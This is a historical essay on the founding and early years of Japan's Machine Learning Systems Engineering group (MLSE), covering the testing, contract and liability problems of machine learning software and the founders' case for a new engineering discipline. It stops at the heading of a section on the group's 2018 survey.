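# The founding and early history of Japan's Machine Learning Systems Engineering group (MLSE)

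## Why software built from data was hard to engineer

The Machine Learning Systems Engineering group (MLSE) is a Japanese forum for people who build, test and operate software that contains machine learning. Its Japanese name, 機械学習工学研究会, means "machine learning engineering research group". It began work in 2018 as a special interest group of the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology (JSSST).

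JSSST is a learned society whose special interest groups are standing groups that each run meetings and projects on one subject. Its directory, *各研究会の紹介*, lists eight of them, including MLSE and groups on programming languages, the foundations of software engineering and dependable systems. Fuyuki Ishikawa, an associate professor at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, played a central part in launching MLSE. In *New Software Engineering for Machine Learning*, a 2018 issue of the institute's magazine NII Today, he described the group's job modestly, saying the organisers would provide a place for discussion, with study sessions, introductions to research from overseas and magazine features. He expected most of the participants to come from companies.

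Software engineering is the body of methods for specifying, designing, testing and maintaining software. Over decades it had given developers a shared sense of when they had done enough. Machine learning gets a program's behaviour from example data instead of written instructions. By 2018 free libraries had made such programs fairly easy to build, but companies still found it hard to sell one as a product and answer for its faults. In the abstract for a workshop session that January, Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues (2018) wrote that existing software engineering hardly worked at all on machine learning and that developers were relying on trial and error.

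### Two ways to convert a temperature

The conventional way to write a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit is to start with the known formula, F = 1.8C + 32, and write it as a line of code. The programmer can then say what the program will do for every input, including inputs that nobody will ever try. This is deductive development, in which people write the rules that the program follows.

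In *Impact of Deep Learning on our Society* (2018), Hiroshi Maruyama described a second way to do this conversion. He was then chief strategy officer of the AI company Preferred Networks and president of JSSST. He had already used the example in December 2017, at a workshop whose proceedings are *機械学習型システム開発へのパラダイム転換*, from CRDS, the strategy centre of the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). He told the workshop that a programmer could buy a Celsius thermometer and a Fahrenheit thermometer and record both readings now and then. In this approach, called inductive development, an algorithm finds a function that imitates the readings, more or less automatically, and the programmer never has to know the formula.

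In an invented example, a program learns to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit from three readings, two of them slightly wrong: 31 °F at 0 °C, 50 °F at 10 °C and 69 °F at 20 °C. The line F = 1.9C + 31 fits all three exactly, so the program has no error on its own data. Compared with the correct formula, F = 1.8C + 32, its error is 0.1C − 1.

| Input (°C) | True value (°F) | Fitted line (°F) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
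| −40 | −40 | −45 | −5 |
| 0 | 32 | 31 | −1 |
| 10 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 20 | 68 | 69 | +1 |
| 100 | 212 | 221 | +9 |

The program is off by at most 1 degree between 0 and 20 degrees, which most users would accept, but it is off by 9 at the boiling point of water. Someone with only the three readings could not fill in the last column, because that requires the true formula, and people mostly use machine learning when they don't have a formula.

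Maruyama drew the same distinction between interpolation (answering between known examples) and extrapolation (answering beyond them). A learned model does very well near its training data, but he told the JST CRDS workshop that it is almost powerless in regions the data do not cover. Customers sometimes asked him for a deep learning system that would cope with emergencies, which he considered impossible. He also cautioned that a model fitted to the past works only if the future follows the same probability distribution. Finally, he noted that nobody can promise a system is 100% correct when its training data are a random sample, since a hundred throws of a die could in principle all come up one.

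A straight line is also an easy case, because it has only two adjustable numbers, or parameters, and its error grows steadily as the input moves away from the data. Deep learning uses networks with far more parameters. Even the toy network in Maruyama's slides, which approximates a curve with a single input, has 141, and an engineer cannot tell by looking at them how the curve will continue beyond the last data point.

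*変わりゆく機械学習と変わらない機械学習* (2019), an article for physicists, dates the turn from deduction to induction in data analysis to the 1980s. The change around 2017 was the use of induction in products, usually mixed with ordinary code. Toshikazu Fukushima of CRDS gave the workshop the example of a system that alerts an administrator when something goes wrong. The old version uses a written condition, such as a sensor reading above 90 degrees. The new version learns the boundary between normal and abnormal from many samples of each, while ordinary code still sends the message. Whoever is responsible for the system has to assure that both parts work, but the established methods cover only the ordinary code.

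### Testing what nobody specified

Between 2017 and 2019 the founders and their colleagues in industry described the resulting gaps, first at meetups and then in print. They returned most often to testing. Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs, so someone must know what the correct outputs are. In deductive development the specification provides them, whereas in inductive development, according to one of Maruyama's slides, the requirements are the training data.

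Shin Nakajima, a software engineering researcher at the National Institute of Informatics, told the JST CRDS workshop that about two years earlier he had asked specialists how they debugged deep learning programs. He was surprised to learn that they did nothing he would recognise as checking a program's correctness. Part of the difficulty is what testers call the oracle problem, which is that they often have no way of knowing the right answer. Nakajima (2018), in *機械学習ソフトウェアの品質*, gave this as the reason why looking for defects in such software is hard. Hiroyuki Sato of the data analysis company BrainPad gave the workshop the example of a shopping site's recommender that displays children's trousers on the page for an adult's cardigan. Nobody can tell by looking whether this is a bug, because there may be a real pattern behind it in the purchase records.

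Developers run regression tests after every change to make sure that what used to work still works. These tests suit software in modules, where developers can repair one part without changing the others. Retraining a model, however, can change all of its outputs at once. If we add a fourth, accurate reading to the invented data, 212 °F at 100 °C, and fit the line again by least squares (the standard method, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors), the new line is roughly F = 1.803C + 31.9. Its error at 100 degrees falls from 9 to about 0.2, and it is also more accurate at 0 and at 20. But at 10 degrees, where the old line gave exactly 50.0, the new one gives 49.9. A regression test that checks this answer to one decimal place would now fail, although it passed with the old, less accurate line.

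This is harmless in a thermometer, but in a system that reads road signs, the input that used to work might be a stop sign. A team that requires a new model to repeat every old success will reject nearly every better model, but if it checks only average accuracy, it may accept a model with a failure that matters. Maruyama listed "How to do 'Regression Test' in ML?" as an open question in slides from February 2018. Nogayama and Maruyama (2019) opened *編集にあたって*, their introduction to a special issue of the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, with a related complaint that recognition accuracy can drop during development or in operation even after thorough training and testing.

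Invariants, conditions that must hold whatever the input, raise a different difficulty. A temperature converter must never return a value below absolute zero, which is −459.67 °F. With the written formula, a programmer can prove that no physically possible input breaks this condition. The line fitted to three readings does break it, returning about −488 °F for an input of absolute zero, −273.15 °C. Simple arithmetic is enough to find this fault because the model has only two parameters. Maruyama told the workshop that in a large network, each of millions of parameters slightly affects the output, so a complete explanation exists but no ordinary person could follow it. An engineer can still add a written rule to catch impossible outputs. Ishikawa recommended a similar approach in NII Today, using rules to secure the most critical parts of a system.

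That works only for conditions somebody has thought to write down. Maruyama's company was penalizing simulated cars for each crash to train them not to collide. He said that an infinite penalty produces a car that does not move. Developers of conventional software take for granted that a car should move, but in a learned system they have to state this requirement and give it a numerical value.

Testers found partial ways around the missing answers. Metamorphic testing checks how outputs relate to one another instead of comparing each with a known answer. A rise of 10 °C should always mean a rise of 18 °F. The fitted line gives 19, so a tester who knows this relation can tell that the line is wrong without knowing any true temperature. *編集にあたって* (2022), the introduction to the same magazine's later special issue on AI quality, calls the technique useful and says that debate had since moved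 towards fairness and privacy.

Maruyama even thought that learned systems might have an advantage in testing. Developers of conventional software mostly judge quality by the process, for example by counting how many reviews a program went through. A learned model can be tested on examples its developers have never seen, which measures the product directly. Those examples have to stay hidden, because developers who keep adjusting a model against the same test examples end up fitting it to them too. Maruyama told the JST CRDS workshop that deep learning researchers were often careless about this. *機械学習応用システムのテストと検証*, the testing article in the 2019 special issue, points out that accuracy is only one side of quality. A customer also wants assurance that the code does what its designers intended.

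### Contracts, trials and real data

Ishikawa told NII Today that for a tax calculator or a staff database, the developer and client can discuss what the system is worth, work out a cost and sign a contract. But nobody knows how accurate a machine learning system will be until it is built, so they cannot settle what to build in the usual way.

Mikiya Tani, who headed a research laboratory at the electronics company NEC, described the commercial side to the JST CRDS workshop. Custom software in Japan sold at cost plus a margin. NEC would have preferred to set prices by the value to the customer, but customers seldom accepted that, and NEC could not easily guarantee a level of predictive accuracy either. It therefore first sold a proof of concept (PoC), a trial to show whether a system was feasible, and negotiated the real project afterwards. The second negotiation often went badly. If a customer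 had asked for a 30% cut in costs and the trial delivered 60%, the customer would acknowledge the value, but if it delivered exactly 30%, the customer was likely to say that NEC had only done what it had agreed to do. Tani had heard that projects outside Japan often stopped at the trial too, though he thought General Electric managed well by taking a percentage of the fuel its customers saved.

Ishikawa warned that a system that works well on trial data will not necessarily work in actual use. Hironobu Fujiyoshi, who works on computer vision at Chubu University, gave the workshop an example. If a pedestrian detector is trained only on pictures from sunny days, every pedestrian it sees has a shadow, and the model learns to find shadows. Its accuracy looks like 100%, and that score is correct for the trial data, but the system will have trouble on cloudy days.

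One of Sato's customers, a conveyor-belt sushi business, wanted forecasts of how much of each topping it would sell so that it could throw less away. It supplied sales records and marketing data, but these didn't cover the weather, social media, whether a part-timer had failed to turn up or how thickly the staff cut the fish, all of which also affected demand. A finished system can also distort its own training data. A recommender raises the sales of the products it recommends, and those sales go into the next round of training, so products it didn't recommend at the start may never be recommended.

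Nogayama and Maruyama asked how a system could detect its own mistakes, which it would need to do to hand doubtful cases to a person. Restricting the system's use is no easier. In *機械学習のための新しいソフトウエア工学* (2018), published in the Japanese edition of NII Today, Nakajima recalled an experiment in which black graffiti on a stop sign made a model read it as a speed limit sign. He said a manufacturer could forbid self-driving on roads with graffiti on the signs, but asked who would be to blame if dirty rainwater then had the same effect.

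This difficulty remains. Suehiro, Thomas and Masai (2025) still teach in the university course *データサイエンス実践「機械学習」* that a model that gets every training answer right may get only half right on new data, and that its scores on training data and new data need not rise together.

The last complaint was that proof-of-concept (PoC) trials would not end. Since nobody can promise 100% accuracy, a client can always say afterwards that the accuracy is not good enough, and without an agreed figure the developer has no basis for calling the work finished. The English edition of Ishikawa's interview mentions too much effort going into PoCs. In the NII Today original he used a harsher phrase, "PoC貧乏" (PoC poverty), and said that cases were turning up everywhere. Sato used "PoC hell" for a slightly different problem, the many projects that finish their trial and go no further. Both men were speaking from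 experience and neither gave numbers. MLSE ran its own survey of engineers in 2018. Ishikawa wanted better tools for discussing accuracy with clients, and he wanted clients to understand before they paid that some of the answers would be wrong.

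## The case for a discipline of machine learning engineering

Maruyama wanted a discipline to fill these gaps and named it 機械学習工学, machine learning engineering. He coined the term, according to *AI応用システムの安全性・信頼性を確保する新世代ソフトウェア工学の確立* (2018), JST CRDS's proposal for national research policy. In January 2018, Ishikawa, Imai and colleagues used it for a new paradigm that would cover how to develop, test and operate machine learning software and would organise what people learned from doing so. A year later, Nogayama and Maruyama took a more practical view. They defined software engineering loosely, as whatever techniques a team needs to finish a product, and wanted the same for products that use machine learning. Nobukazu Yoshioka of the National Institute of Informatics (NII), a co-author of the January abstract, described the field in his JST project outline as a fusion of software engineering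 and machine learning theory.

Machine learning engineering overlaps with three other activities. One is research on learning algorithms, which looks for better ways to fit a model to data. Masashi Sugiyama, who directed an AI research centre at the RIKEN institute, told NII Today that these researchers solve neat problems under neat assumptions, which soon change in real applications. The engineers who apply the algorithms then run into problems and send the researchers back to their theory. Machine learning engineering deals with the problems that arise between theory and application.

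Other people use machine learning to help write software. There the tool is learned, but the finished product may be entirely ordinary code.

MLOps, the practice of deploying and running models, is the closest of the three. Asei Sugiyama's *MLOps に至るまで* (2026) describes it as an extension of DevOps, in which one team develops and operates a service and improves it from feedback. MLOps adds an automated pipeline that keeps retraining the model. Machine learning engineering includes this work but starts earlier, with deciding what to promise a client. In the abstract of his 2022 keynote, *Machine Learning Systems Engineering*, Maruyama said the field covers requirements, testing and quality assurance, tools and computing infrastructure, and operation and management.

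The Japanese name has no word for "systems", but the English title of the January 2018 session already included the word, most likely because the founders cared about the whole product and not just the model. Maruyama explained to the JST workshop that a model depends on the steps that clean and convert its input, and that it loses accuracy if those steps differ between training and use. Testing the model alone would miss this. Ishikawa likewise told NII Today that the researchers' job was to create "entire systems". JST CRDS went further and included hardware and safety engineering.

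### The argument

The founders made their case in talks and short articles. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies are putting learned components into more and more products.
2. Existing software engineering does not cover those components.
3. In the software crisis of the 1960s, when too few people could write reliable software, the profession responded by building a discipline.
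4. Engineers should therefore build a similar discipline now.

Maruyama began with a shortage of people, citing a 2016 forecast by Japan's economy ministry that the country would be short of 48,000 specialists by 2020. He told the JST workshop that the industry had faced a similar shortage when IBM brought out its System/360 mainframe. People worried that nobody could write software for such a powerful computer, because programming meant assembly language (instructions close to the machine's own) and hardly anyone could do it. He said software engineering began there, and FORTRAN and object-oriented programming followed. He wanted more people in the field, but he saw little use in blindly teaching them Chainer, his own company's deep learning library, before there was a method to teach.

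Maruyama also saw engineering as an agreement between engineers and society, in which engineers add safety factors to what theory tells them. For example, with a safety factor of 2, a builder makes a beam that has to hold 5 tonnes strong enough for 10. Engineers cannot derive that factor from theory alone, because it depends on experience and on how much risk people will accept. Nobody had agreed on anything similar for learned systems. If he was right, better algorithms would not be enough, because the public also has to accept a margin of error.

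### The JST workshop of December 2017

JST CRDS presented the argument to a small, critical audience on 8 December 2017, at an afternoon workshop in Tokyo on the shift to systems built by machine learning. Toshikazu Fukushima, who had already interviewed more than a dozen experts, introduced the subject. The five invited speakers were Maruyama, Nakajima, Tani, Fujiyoshi and Sato. Akira Maeda, who ran a JST funding programme, then explained what it might pay for.

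Fukushima sorted the technical problems by stage of development and by component. Developers had no accepted way to judge whether a dataset was good enough. They could not test a learned system piece by piece and then assemble it. They also had to decide which tasks to give to learned parts and which to ordinary code, and how the system should recover when a learned part failed. The legal problems he listed included product liability, recalls, intellectual property and privacy.

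The speakers also described problems from their own work. Fujiyoshi's team had entered Amazon's 2017 contest for robots that pick and stow goods, where the organisers revealed half the items only 45 minutes before the start. To prepare, his students took 11,960 photographs of 97 kinds of item and labelled them by hand. The team came third in stowing. However, Amazon's warehouses held more than 50,000 products and the number grew daily, so nobody could prepare for real use this way.

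Maruyama described distillation, in which someone sends queries to another company's model and trains a new model on the answers. The new model performs much like the original but is completely different inside, and there was no consensus on whether it counts as a copy. Tani wondered how a company could charge for it.

The workshop report recommended research in a new field between software engineering and AI, and training for its researchers. It also called for quality standards and for rules on intellectual property, privacy and ethics. Nakajima wanted independent bodies to certify systems at graded levels, like the seven in the Common Criteria for computer security, so that a game would not have to meet the same standard as a car. Maruyama thought the strongest candidate for a national project was research that would let Japan write the world standard for judging quality. Maeda replied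 that this sounded more like a job for the economy ministry, and that he expected few university researchers to volunteer for work on standards.

### Is the problem new?

Some of Fukushima's interviewees doubted that learned components mattered much yet. One said they were still a small share of all systems and that the quality problems of huge conventional systems were more pressing. That was a fair point in 2017, although a small share can still matter a great deal if it includes the dangerous uses. JST CRDS judged an application by how serious a mistake would be, how far the system's output decides what happens, and how well anyone can control its surroundings. Online shops and post offices had used machine learning for over ten years, but JST CRDS rated their mistakes as minor and their surroundings as easy to control. It rated mistakes by self-driving cars as serious and their surroundings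 as hard to control.

Maeda attacked the claim that existing methods did not cover machine learning. He said that machines that read handwritten postcodes had never been 100% accurate, and that customers accepted an accuracy of, say, 99.9%. He repeatedly asked what machine learning had changed.

Nakajima answered that the author of an ordinary function can set a precondition, such as that its input must lie between 1 and 10, and the program can reject anything else, but nobody knew how to write one for a whole dataset. Fukushima, who had once developed postal readers, said that post offices were satisfied with them because so much mail went through the machines every day that the staff could see every kind of error. Maruyama conceded the point, saying that the problem was old and that it would be fine if customers understood that they were buying something like a postcode reader.

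This is a large concession from the man who named the field, and it doesn't fit well with the January 2018 abstract's claim that existing methods hardly work at all. Sato offered a better defence, arguing that machine learning had spread to new kinds of work, each with different standards of quality. For example, a carmaker cannot learn from a million crashes the way a post office can learn from a million misread envelopes.

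By 2022 Maruyama was describing the group's purpose more carefully, as discussing which existing practices could be applied to machine learning and which were missing. NII's *AIは第3次経済革命の担い手になれるだろうか* (2020), a research poster, notes that learned components usually sit inside conventional software, where the knowledge of software engineers still applies. Ishikawa's proposal to guard critical parts with rules depends on this. Another of Fukushima's interviewees said that developers were already separating the functions that lives depend on from those that are just convenient, and adding a backup method for when the learned part fails.

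Nakajima gave the workshop the most careful account of what was missing. Engineers have long controlled systems they cannot fully specify, such as chemical plants. They run experiments, fit simple equations to the results and base the controller on those equations. This method closely resembles machine learning, so he compared both with ordinary embedded software, which runs inside devices.

| | Embedded software | Control engineering | Statistical machine learning |
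|---|---|---|---|
| Where the behaviour comes from | A written specification | Experiments on the plant | A training program run on a dataset |
| What has to be complete | The inputs tested | The experiments | The dataset |
| Why uncertainty remains | The model is simplified | The model is simplified | Engineers see only a sample |

In the first two cases, he said, engineers could reduce the uncertainty with more work and stop when the cost got too high. In machine learning they cannot remove it, because they never see the probability distribution behind their sample. He was tentative about this, and the distinction is probably less sharp than he suggested. Control engineers can also run only a finite number of experiments, though they usually know some of the physics, which limits how wrong their equations can be.

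He found a similar problem in the rules for safety. The international standard treats software failures as systematic, meaning they come from design mistakes, whereas hardware can also fail at random. A learned component seems to fail in both ways. A bug in the training program is a design mistake, but an unlucky sample looks more like a random fault. An engineer who follows only the rules for software would miss the random faults.

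### Does the 1960s comparison hold?

Maruyama is wrong that FORTRAN was a response to the IBM System/360, because FORTRAN came out in 1957, seven years before IBM announced that machine. The comparison with a shortage of programmers is also weak. In the 1960s few people could write code, whereas the hard part of a learned program was showing that it was reliable. A forecast of a shortage of specialists does not show that specialists lack a method.

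According to Nogayama and Maruyama, when software spread into private business about half a century earlier, projects ran late, went over budget and produced poor work. Researchers then developed methods for gathering requirements, writing programs, managing projects, checking quality and maintaining the result. Nogayama and Maruyama expected engineers to overcome the problems of machine learning in the same way.

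It is less clear that the earlier effort succeeded. Maruyama told the workshop that released software still had about 0.4 known defects per thousand lines, or 400 in a program of a million lines, and that the figure for safety-critical systems was similar. He was defending deep learning against critics who compared it with a perfection that ordinary software had never reached, but the figure also counts against offering software engineering as the cure. In a note he sent after the workshop, Nakajima cited Peter Neumann, who had collected reports of computer failures since 1985. Neumann found that research on reducing risk had made steady progress while failures kept increasing, because new technology spread faster than the means to make it safe. It is also hard to tell which methods helped, because nobody can run a large software project twice under controlled conditions.

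The best reply is that the founders needed only a partial solution. Software engineering gave ordinary programmers shared methods for work that had once depended on a few experts, and gave clients some idea of what competent work looked like. Neumann's complaint also supports their case, because it is a reason to start developing methods before the products are widespread.

### A new discipline or a longer old one?

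Someone could accept these arguments and still think software engineering only needed extending. JST CRDS came close to that position. It described a "next-generation software engineering" that covered both written and learned components, and said this was roughly what people in Japan called machine learning engineering and people abroad called "Software 2.0". The January session was subtitled "Software Engineering for Machine Learning".

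Maruyama's June 2021 slides on manufacturing and software contain the best argument for continuity between conventional programming and machine learning. In test-driven development, programmers write a test first and then just enough code to pass it. The tests, a list of inputs x and correct outputs y, serve as the specification. Maruyama described fitting a line as programming too. The program is f(x) = ax + b, and writing it means finding a and b. The training data T replace the tests, and an error measure L(T, θ), where θ is the pair (a, b), replaces pass or fail. The developer looks for the θ that minimizes L. For a deep network, θ contains vastly more numbers, but in each case the developer searches a space of possible programs for one that matches the examples.

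The difference is how much the programmer knows about the cases between the examples. Someone who writes a temperature converter test by test also knows the formula, so they can reject code that passes for the wrong reason. The line F = 1.9C + 31 from the invented thermometer readings passes all three of its tests, and nothing in the search would reject it.

The technical case for a separate discipline is moderate, and the social case is probably stronger. Nakajima wrote in his workshop note that the machine learning and software engineering research communities had not been talking to each other. Machine learning researchers wanted to make new things possible, while software engineers cared about productivity and dependability. The work needed people from both communities, but neither had an obvious place for it.

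Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, also called for a new branch of engineering in his April 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. He described an ultrasound scan during his wife's pregnancy. A geneticist saw white spots that were supposed to indicate a raised risk of Down syndrome, but Jordan found that the statistics came from an older study that used a lower-resolution machine. He suspected that the newer machine was showing more noise. The problem came from how people had combined data from different times and places, so a better algorithm would not have fixed it. He compared the situation to the time before civil engineering, when people built bridges and some collapsed. His proposed discipline was broader than Maruyama's and included the social sciences.

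The more recent view from inside the group leans towards seeing machine learning engineering as an extension of existing practice. In his slides of May 2026, Sugiyama, who now chairs MLSE, traces MLOps back through DevOps and agile development to the Toyota Production System, the carmaker's method of cutting waste and improving work in small, measured steps. He also treats Toyota's problem-solving cycle, which includes data collection and before-and-after comparisons, as equivalent to the framework of data science, so on his account much of the practice is older than software engineering.

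He also discusses spec-driven development, a method that Amazon's cloud business introduced with its programming tool Kiro. Kiro turns a prompt into written requirements, then generates code from them. Written specifications are therefore useful again, even when a learned system does the programming. But somebody must still be able to say what the program should do, and the founders worried most about systems for which nobody could.

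## How the group was formed and what it set out to do

MLSE began with an email from Maruyama to a software engineer. Maruyama had spent 26 years at IBM Research, where he directed the Tokyo laboratory from 2006 to 2009, and had then been a professor at the Institute of Statistical Mathematics. He joined Preferred Networks in April 2016. That year he gave a keynote at a symposium on requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with working out what a client needs. He argued that the training data are the requirements. If so, specialists in written requirements, such as those in his audience, have to rethink much of their job.

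According to the slides for his December 2022 keynote, Maruyama emailed Mikio Aoyama, a professor of software engineering at Nanzan University, to ask whether software engineers could help found a discipline for systems built with machine learning. Aoyama proposed a panel at the 2017 Software Engineering Symposium, a Japanese research conference, and moderated it. The panellists were Ishikawa, a software engineering researcher, and two people from companies that used machine learning, Koichi Hamada of the internet company DeNA and Maruyama.

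At the meetups that followed, engineers compared their difficulties with testing, contracts and data. In December 2017, Maruyama and Nakajima raised the same concerns at the JST CRDS workshop, where the audience was interested in research policy.

In January 2018 Ishikawa, Takeo Imai, Maruyama and Nobukazu Yoshioka ran a session at a winter workshop in Miyajima, near Hiroshima. They wanted to hear from machine learning engineers as well as software engineers. Participants could present research, describe a problem, report what they were trying at work or just talk about what they would like to try. This open format was sensible because the field had few results, and a normal call for papers would have excluded most of the people who had the problems.

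JSSST recognised MLSE as a special interest group in April 2018.

### Why a learned society?

A special interest group has a chair and a permanent place in its parent society, while the meetups the founders could have continued depend on someone volunteering to organise the next one. Such a group also belongs to no company, which probably helped when engineers from competing firms were expected to tell each other what had gone wrong.

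The founders probably chose JSSST because Maruyama was its president at the time. The choice was less obvious because the Information Processing Society of Japan published the proceedings of the January workshop and later carried the founders' special issue in its magazine. JSSST also had a group on the foundations of software engineering, which could in principle have taken on the subject. However, that group was for software engineering researchers, so it would have been an odd fit for the machine learning engineers the founders also needed.

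In the closing essay of the Japanese edition of NII Today, Yoshioka gave another reason for mixing researchers and practitioners. The essay is titled 工学研究コミュニティの本来の姿, roughly "what an engineering research community is meant to be". He argued that research on making software is pointless unless the people who make software use it. Yet companies were sending fewer people to software engineering meetings. He warned that without them, university researchers may imagine problems that do not exist and work on solutions nobody will use. So he saw MLSE partly as a way to repair software engineering research, whereas Maruyama had started from what machine learning lacked.

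Ishikawa had expected most participants to come from companies because he knew so many worried engineers there. By September 2018, according to Yoshioka, more than 70% did. Yoshioka described the meetings as a rare chance for researchers to hear directly from developers, and said they gave researchers more than enough problems to work on.

A majority from industry also has a drawback, because people with a product to deliver want help with this year's problem, and a general method may take much longer. Yoshioka wrote that the community was still at an early stage, mostly sharing and sorting problems that people had met at work, and that the researchers still had to prove they could contribute. His research interest was in how to combine statistical learning with the rules and logic of ordinary software. He compared a good combination to the way people use both reasoning and intuition from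 experience.

This mix seems to have been unusual among JSSST's special interest groups. Seven of the eight groups in the society's directory have a chair from a university. MLSE's listed chair, Imai, works at the company Idein and is one of at least three people who have chaired the group.

### The kickoff symposium

MLSE held its kickoff symposium in Tokyo on 17 May 2018. Maruyama's 2022 slides give the date as March, which is almost certainly a mistake. Masashi Sugiyama, the director of RIKEN's AI centre, spoke at the symposium and lists it under 17 May in the record of talks on his University of Tokyo website. That record includes even minor events, such as a school's study camp, and its four entries for March 2018 are all for other events.

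The other evidence also supports May. Masashi Sugiyama recorded the event as the kickoff of a JSSST group, and JSSST did not recognise the group until April. The report that Maruyama cited for the symposium came out in June, a reasonable delay after an event in mid-May but a long one after an event in March. Maruyama was also recalling the event more than four years later, and could easily have said "March" instead of "May".

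Maruyama said more than 500 people attended the kickoff, but he misremembered the month, so the number is best treated as approximate. Masashi Sugiyama told NII Today that summer that he had recently been to an MLSE meeting, presumably the kickoff, and had been struck by the enthusiasm of the people there, which would fit a large turnout. In the Japanese edition, his word was closer to "shocked".

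The six speakers were three researchers (Aoyama, Masashi Sugiyama and Nakajima) and three people from industry (Takuya Kudo, Aki Ariga and Takahiro Kubo). Aoyama had been involved since Maruyama's first email, and Nakajima had already argued for new methods at the JST workshop.

Unlike the other researchers, Masashi Sugiyama worked on the algorithms themselves. In the six weeks before the symposium, he had spoken in Darmstadt, Montreal, Toronto and Vancouver on "Machine learning from weak supervision", which means learning from labels that are incomplete or cheap to collect. This matters to engineers because good labels are expensive, as Fujiyoshi's robotics team had found. Sugiyama told NII Today that in fields outside internet services, such as manufacturing and medicine, everyone was struggling to collect data.

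He also knew how hard it was to get algorithms into use. Implementing a special algorithm for every problem takes time and money, because engineers have to study each one. He had therefore built a framework of several fairly general algorithms, all based on estimating the ratio between two probability densities, and companies had used it. This reduces the work of implementation, but someone still has to build and maintain the product around the algorithm, and he said software engineers were essential for that. His centre had more than 600 researchers, counting part-timers, but few worked on software engineering, so he was grateful for the invitation.

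Nakajima was trying to work out what "quality" should mean for a learned system. In his interview in the same issue he divided it into three parts:

- **Product quality** is the reliability of the thing the developers made, including whether the program has bugs.
- **Service quality** is whether the model's answers meet expectations.
- **Platform quality** is whether the tools for checking results, adjusting the data and retraining work properly.

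Nakajima's example was a program that learns to read handwritten numerals from 1 to 10. It will probably misread a number written in Chinese characters. The developers can decide that they should have included Chinese characters and retrain the program, or decide that the user was wrong to enter one and restrict how people may use it. The program may be free of bugs in either case. Nakajima argued that developers have to keep making such decisions after they see the results, so they also depend on the tools that support this cycle.

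The division helps explain why the founders wanted a group drawn from more than one profession. Software engineers have long experience with bugs, and machine learning researchers know how to improve a model's answers. The third part needs both, along with someone who knows how customers use the system.

### The aims

In his 2018 interview, Ishikawa promised study sessions, overseas research and magazine features, all ways of sharing knowledge. He called the organisers facilitators and did not present them as experts with a method to teach. In their introduction to the January 2019 special issue, Nogayama and Maruyama wrote that members exchanged information about methods and tools and tried to organise what they knew into a systematic body of knowledge. The two editors asked readers to visit the group and share what they had learned.

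The group was easy to join. When MLSE advertised its seminar on machine learning and software engineering at NII in December 2018, it also invited readers to sign up for its discussions on Slack, an online chat service.

It is fairly easy for teams to exchange experience but harder to organise it, because two teams can both solve a problem without learning whether the same solution would work for a third. The researchers were supposed to compare the cases and work out which details mattered.

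Ishikawa's most ambitious aim was to get users, as well as clients, to accept that learned systems make mistakes. Carmakers were working hard on self-driving cars, he said, but if an accident happened before the public accepted that such systems make mistakes, people could overreact, leading to too much regulation. He wanted engineers to be able to work without unreasonable worries.

One objection is that engineers benefit when the public expects less of them, and that a careless developer would also say "no system is perfect". Ishikawa partly answered this by saying that engineers must do their best to close the technical gaps. But clients still need a way to tell an unavoidable error from poor work, and in 2018 the profession had not agreed on one.

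Souichirou Kozuka, a law professor at Gakushuin University, discussed the legal side of this in the same issue of NII Today. Japan's product liability law covers physical goods, so it does not apply directly to software alone, but it does cover products that contain software. The test is whether the product is as safe as people can ordinarily expect, and Kozuka thought the same test applied when data had replaced written rules. He did not think the test required perfect safety. Rockets are not completely safe either, so their builders provide several ways to abort a launch, and nobody bans scissors just because they can be used as a weapon.

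This supports Ishikawa's view that society can accept imperfect systems. But Kozuka also said that a company that sells a product without dealing with its risks has failed in its duty of care and can expect legal action. Public understanding might therefore lead to fairer treatment of a careful developer, but it would not excuse one who ignored a known weakness. Kozuka thought that nobody in Japan wanted to take on risk, so people involved in an accident got more blame than they deserved. He suggested considering liability without fault, under which a company pays for the harm even if it did nothing wrong.

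He also gave a reason to think that clients needed educating. Suruga Bank had sued IBM over the development of its core banking system, and Kozuka's impression was that the two sides had understood the project very differently. That project involved conventional software, and there is even more room for misunderstanding when a company buys a system whose accuracy nobody can promise in advance.

Nakajima wanted the public to have more say than Ishikawa's aim implied. He proposed sorting uses of machine learning by whether developers can predict the incoming data, whether a machine or only a person can check the answers, and how serious a failure would be. He said companies should start with uses where failures do little harm, and that where lives are at stake, the system should only support a human decision.

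Nakajima also cited the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and argued that people should not build an advanced technology they cannot properly control, even if they are technically able to. Nakajima thought the same might be true of some uses of AI, and that society as a whole should decide. He had already called for independent certifiers at the JST workshop. He thought they should test a system's resistance to attack, clarify the conditions for using it and determine who was responsible for failures. He also wanted developers to share accident reports, as the aviation industry does.

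Ishikawa and Nakajima agreed that engineers could not settle these questions alone. Ishikawa worried more that an uninformed public would reject useful systems, while Nakajima worried more that companies would build systems they could not control. The group's planned activities addressed Ishikawa's concern better, because study sessions and articles can explain a technology but do not give anyone the power to stop it.

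### Who started it, and when?

NII Today said Ishikawa played "a central role" in launching the group. Its English edition understated his post by calling him the organiser of a "workshop", while the Japanese edition called him the 主査, or chair, of the special interest group. Maruyama's account starts with his own keynote and his email to Aoyama, and introduces Ishikawa as a panellist.

Both accounts come from interested parties. NII publishes the magazine and employed Ishikawa, and Maruyama was describing his own part more than four years later. But both accounts can be right, because Maruyama explained how the conversation between the two fields started, while NII was introducing the person who ran the group that came out of it.

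The January 2018 abstract is the best evidence from before the launch. It lists the four organisers in Japanese alphabetical order, so Ishikawa's name coming first proves little. The abstract confirms that Ishikawa and Maruyama were working together by then, and that Imai and Yoshioka were among the founders although neither had been on the 2017 panel. Yoshioka also wrote in September 2018 that he was helping to run the community. He and Ishikawa worked in the same division of NII, so the institute arguably supplied much of the organising. Aoyama is the person most easily overlooked, because NII Today left him out of its account of the launch and he was not one of the January organisers. Without his panel, however, Maruyama's question might not have gone further than an email.

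The sources also give different years for the group's start, because people were meeting before they had an official group. In the abstract for his 2022 keynote, Maruyama wrote that "we launched a community" in 2017, and he titled the talk as a look back at five years of activities. Nogayama and Maruyama wrote that the group began its activities as a JSSST group in 2018.

| What counts as the beginning | Date |
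|---|---|
| Aoyama's panel and the meetups after it | 2017 |
| JSSST's recognition of the group | April 2018 |
| The kickoff symposium | 17 May 2018 |

For the community, 2017 is the better date. MLSE as a special interest group dates from April 2018.

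## What the group did in its first years

### The 2018 survey

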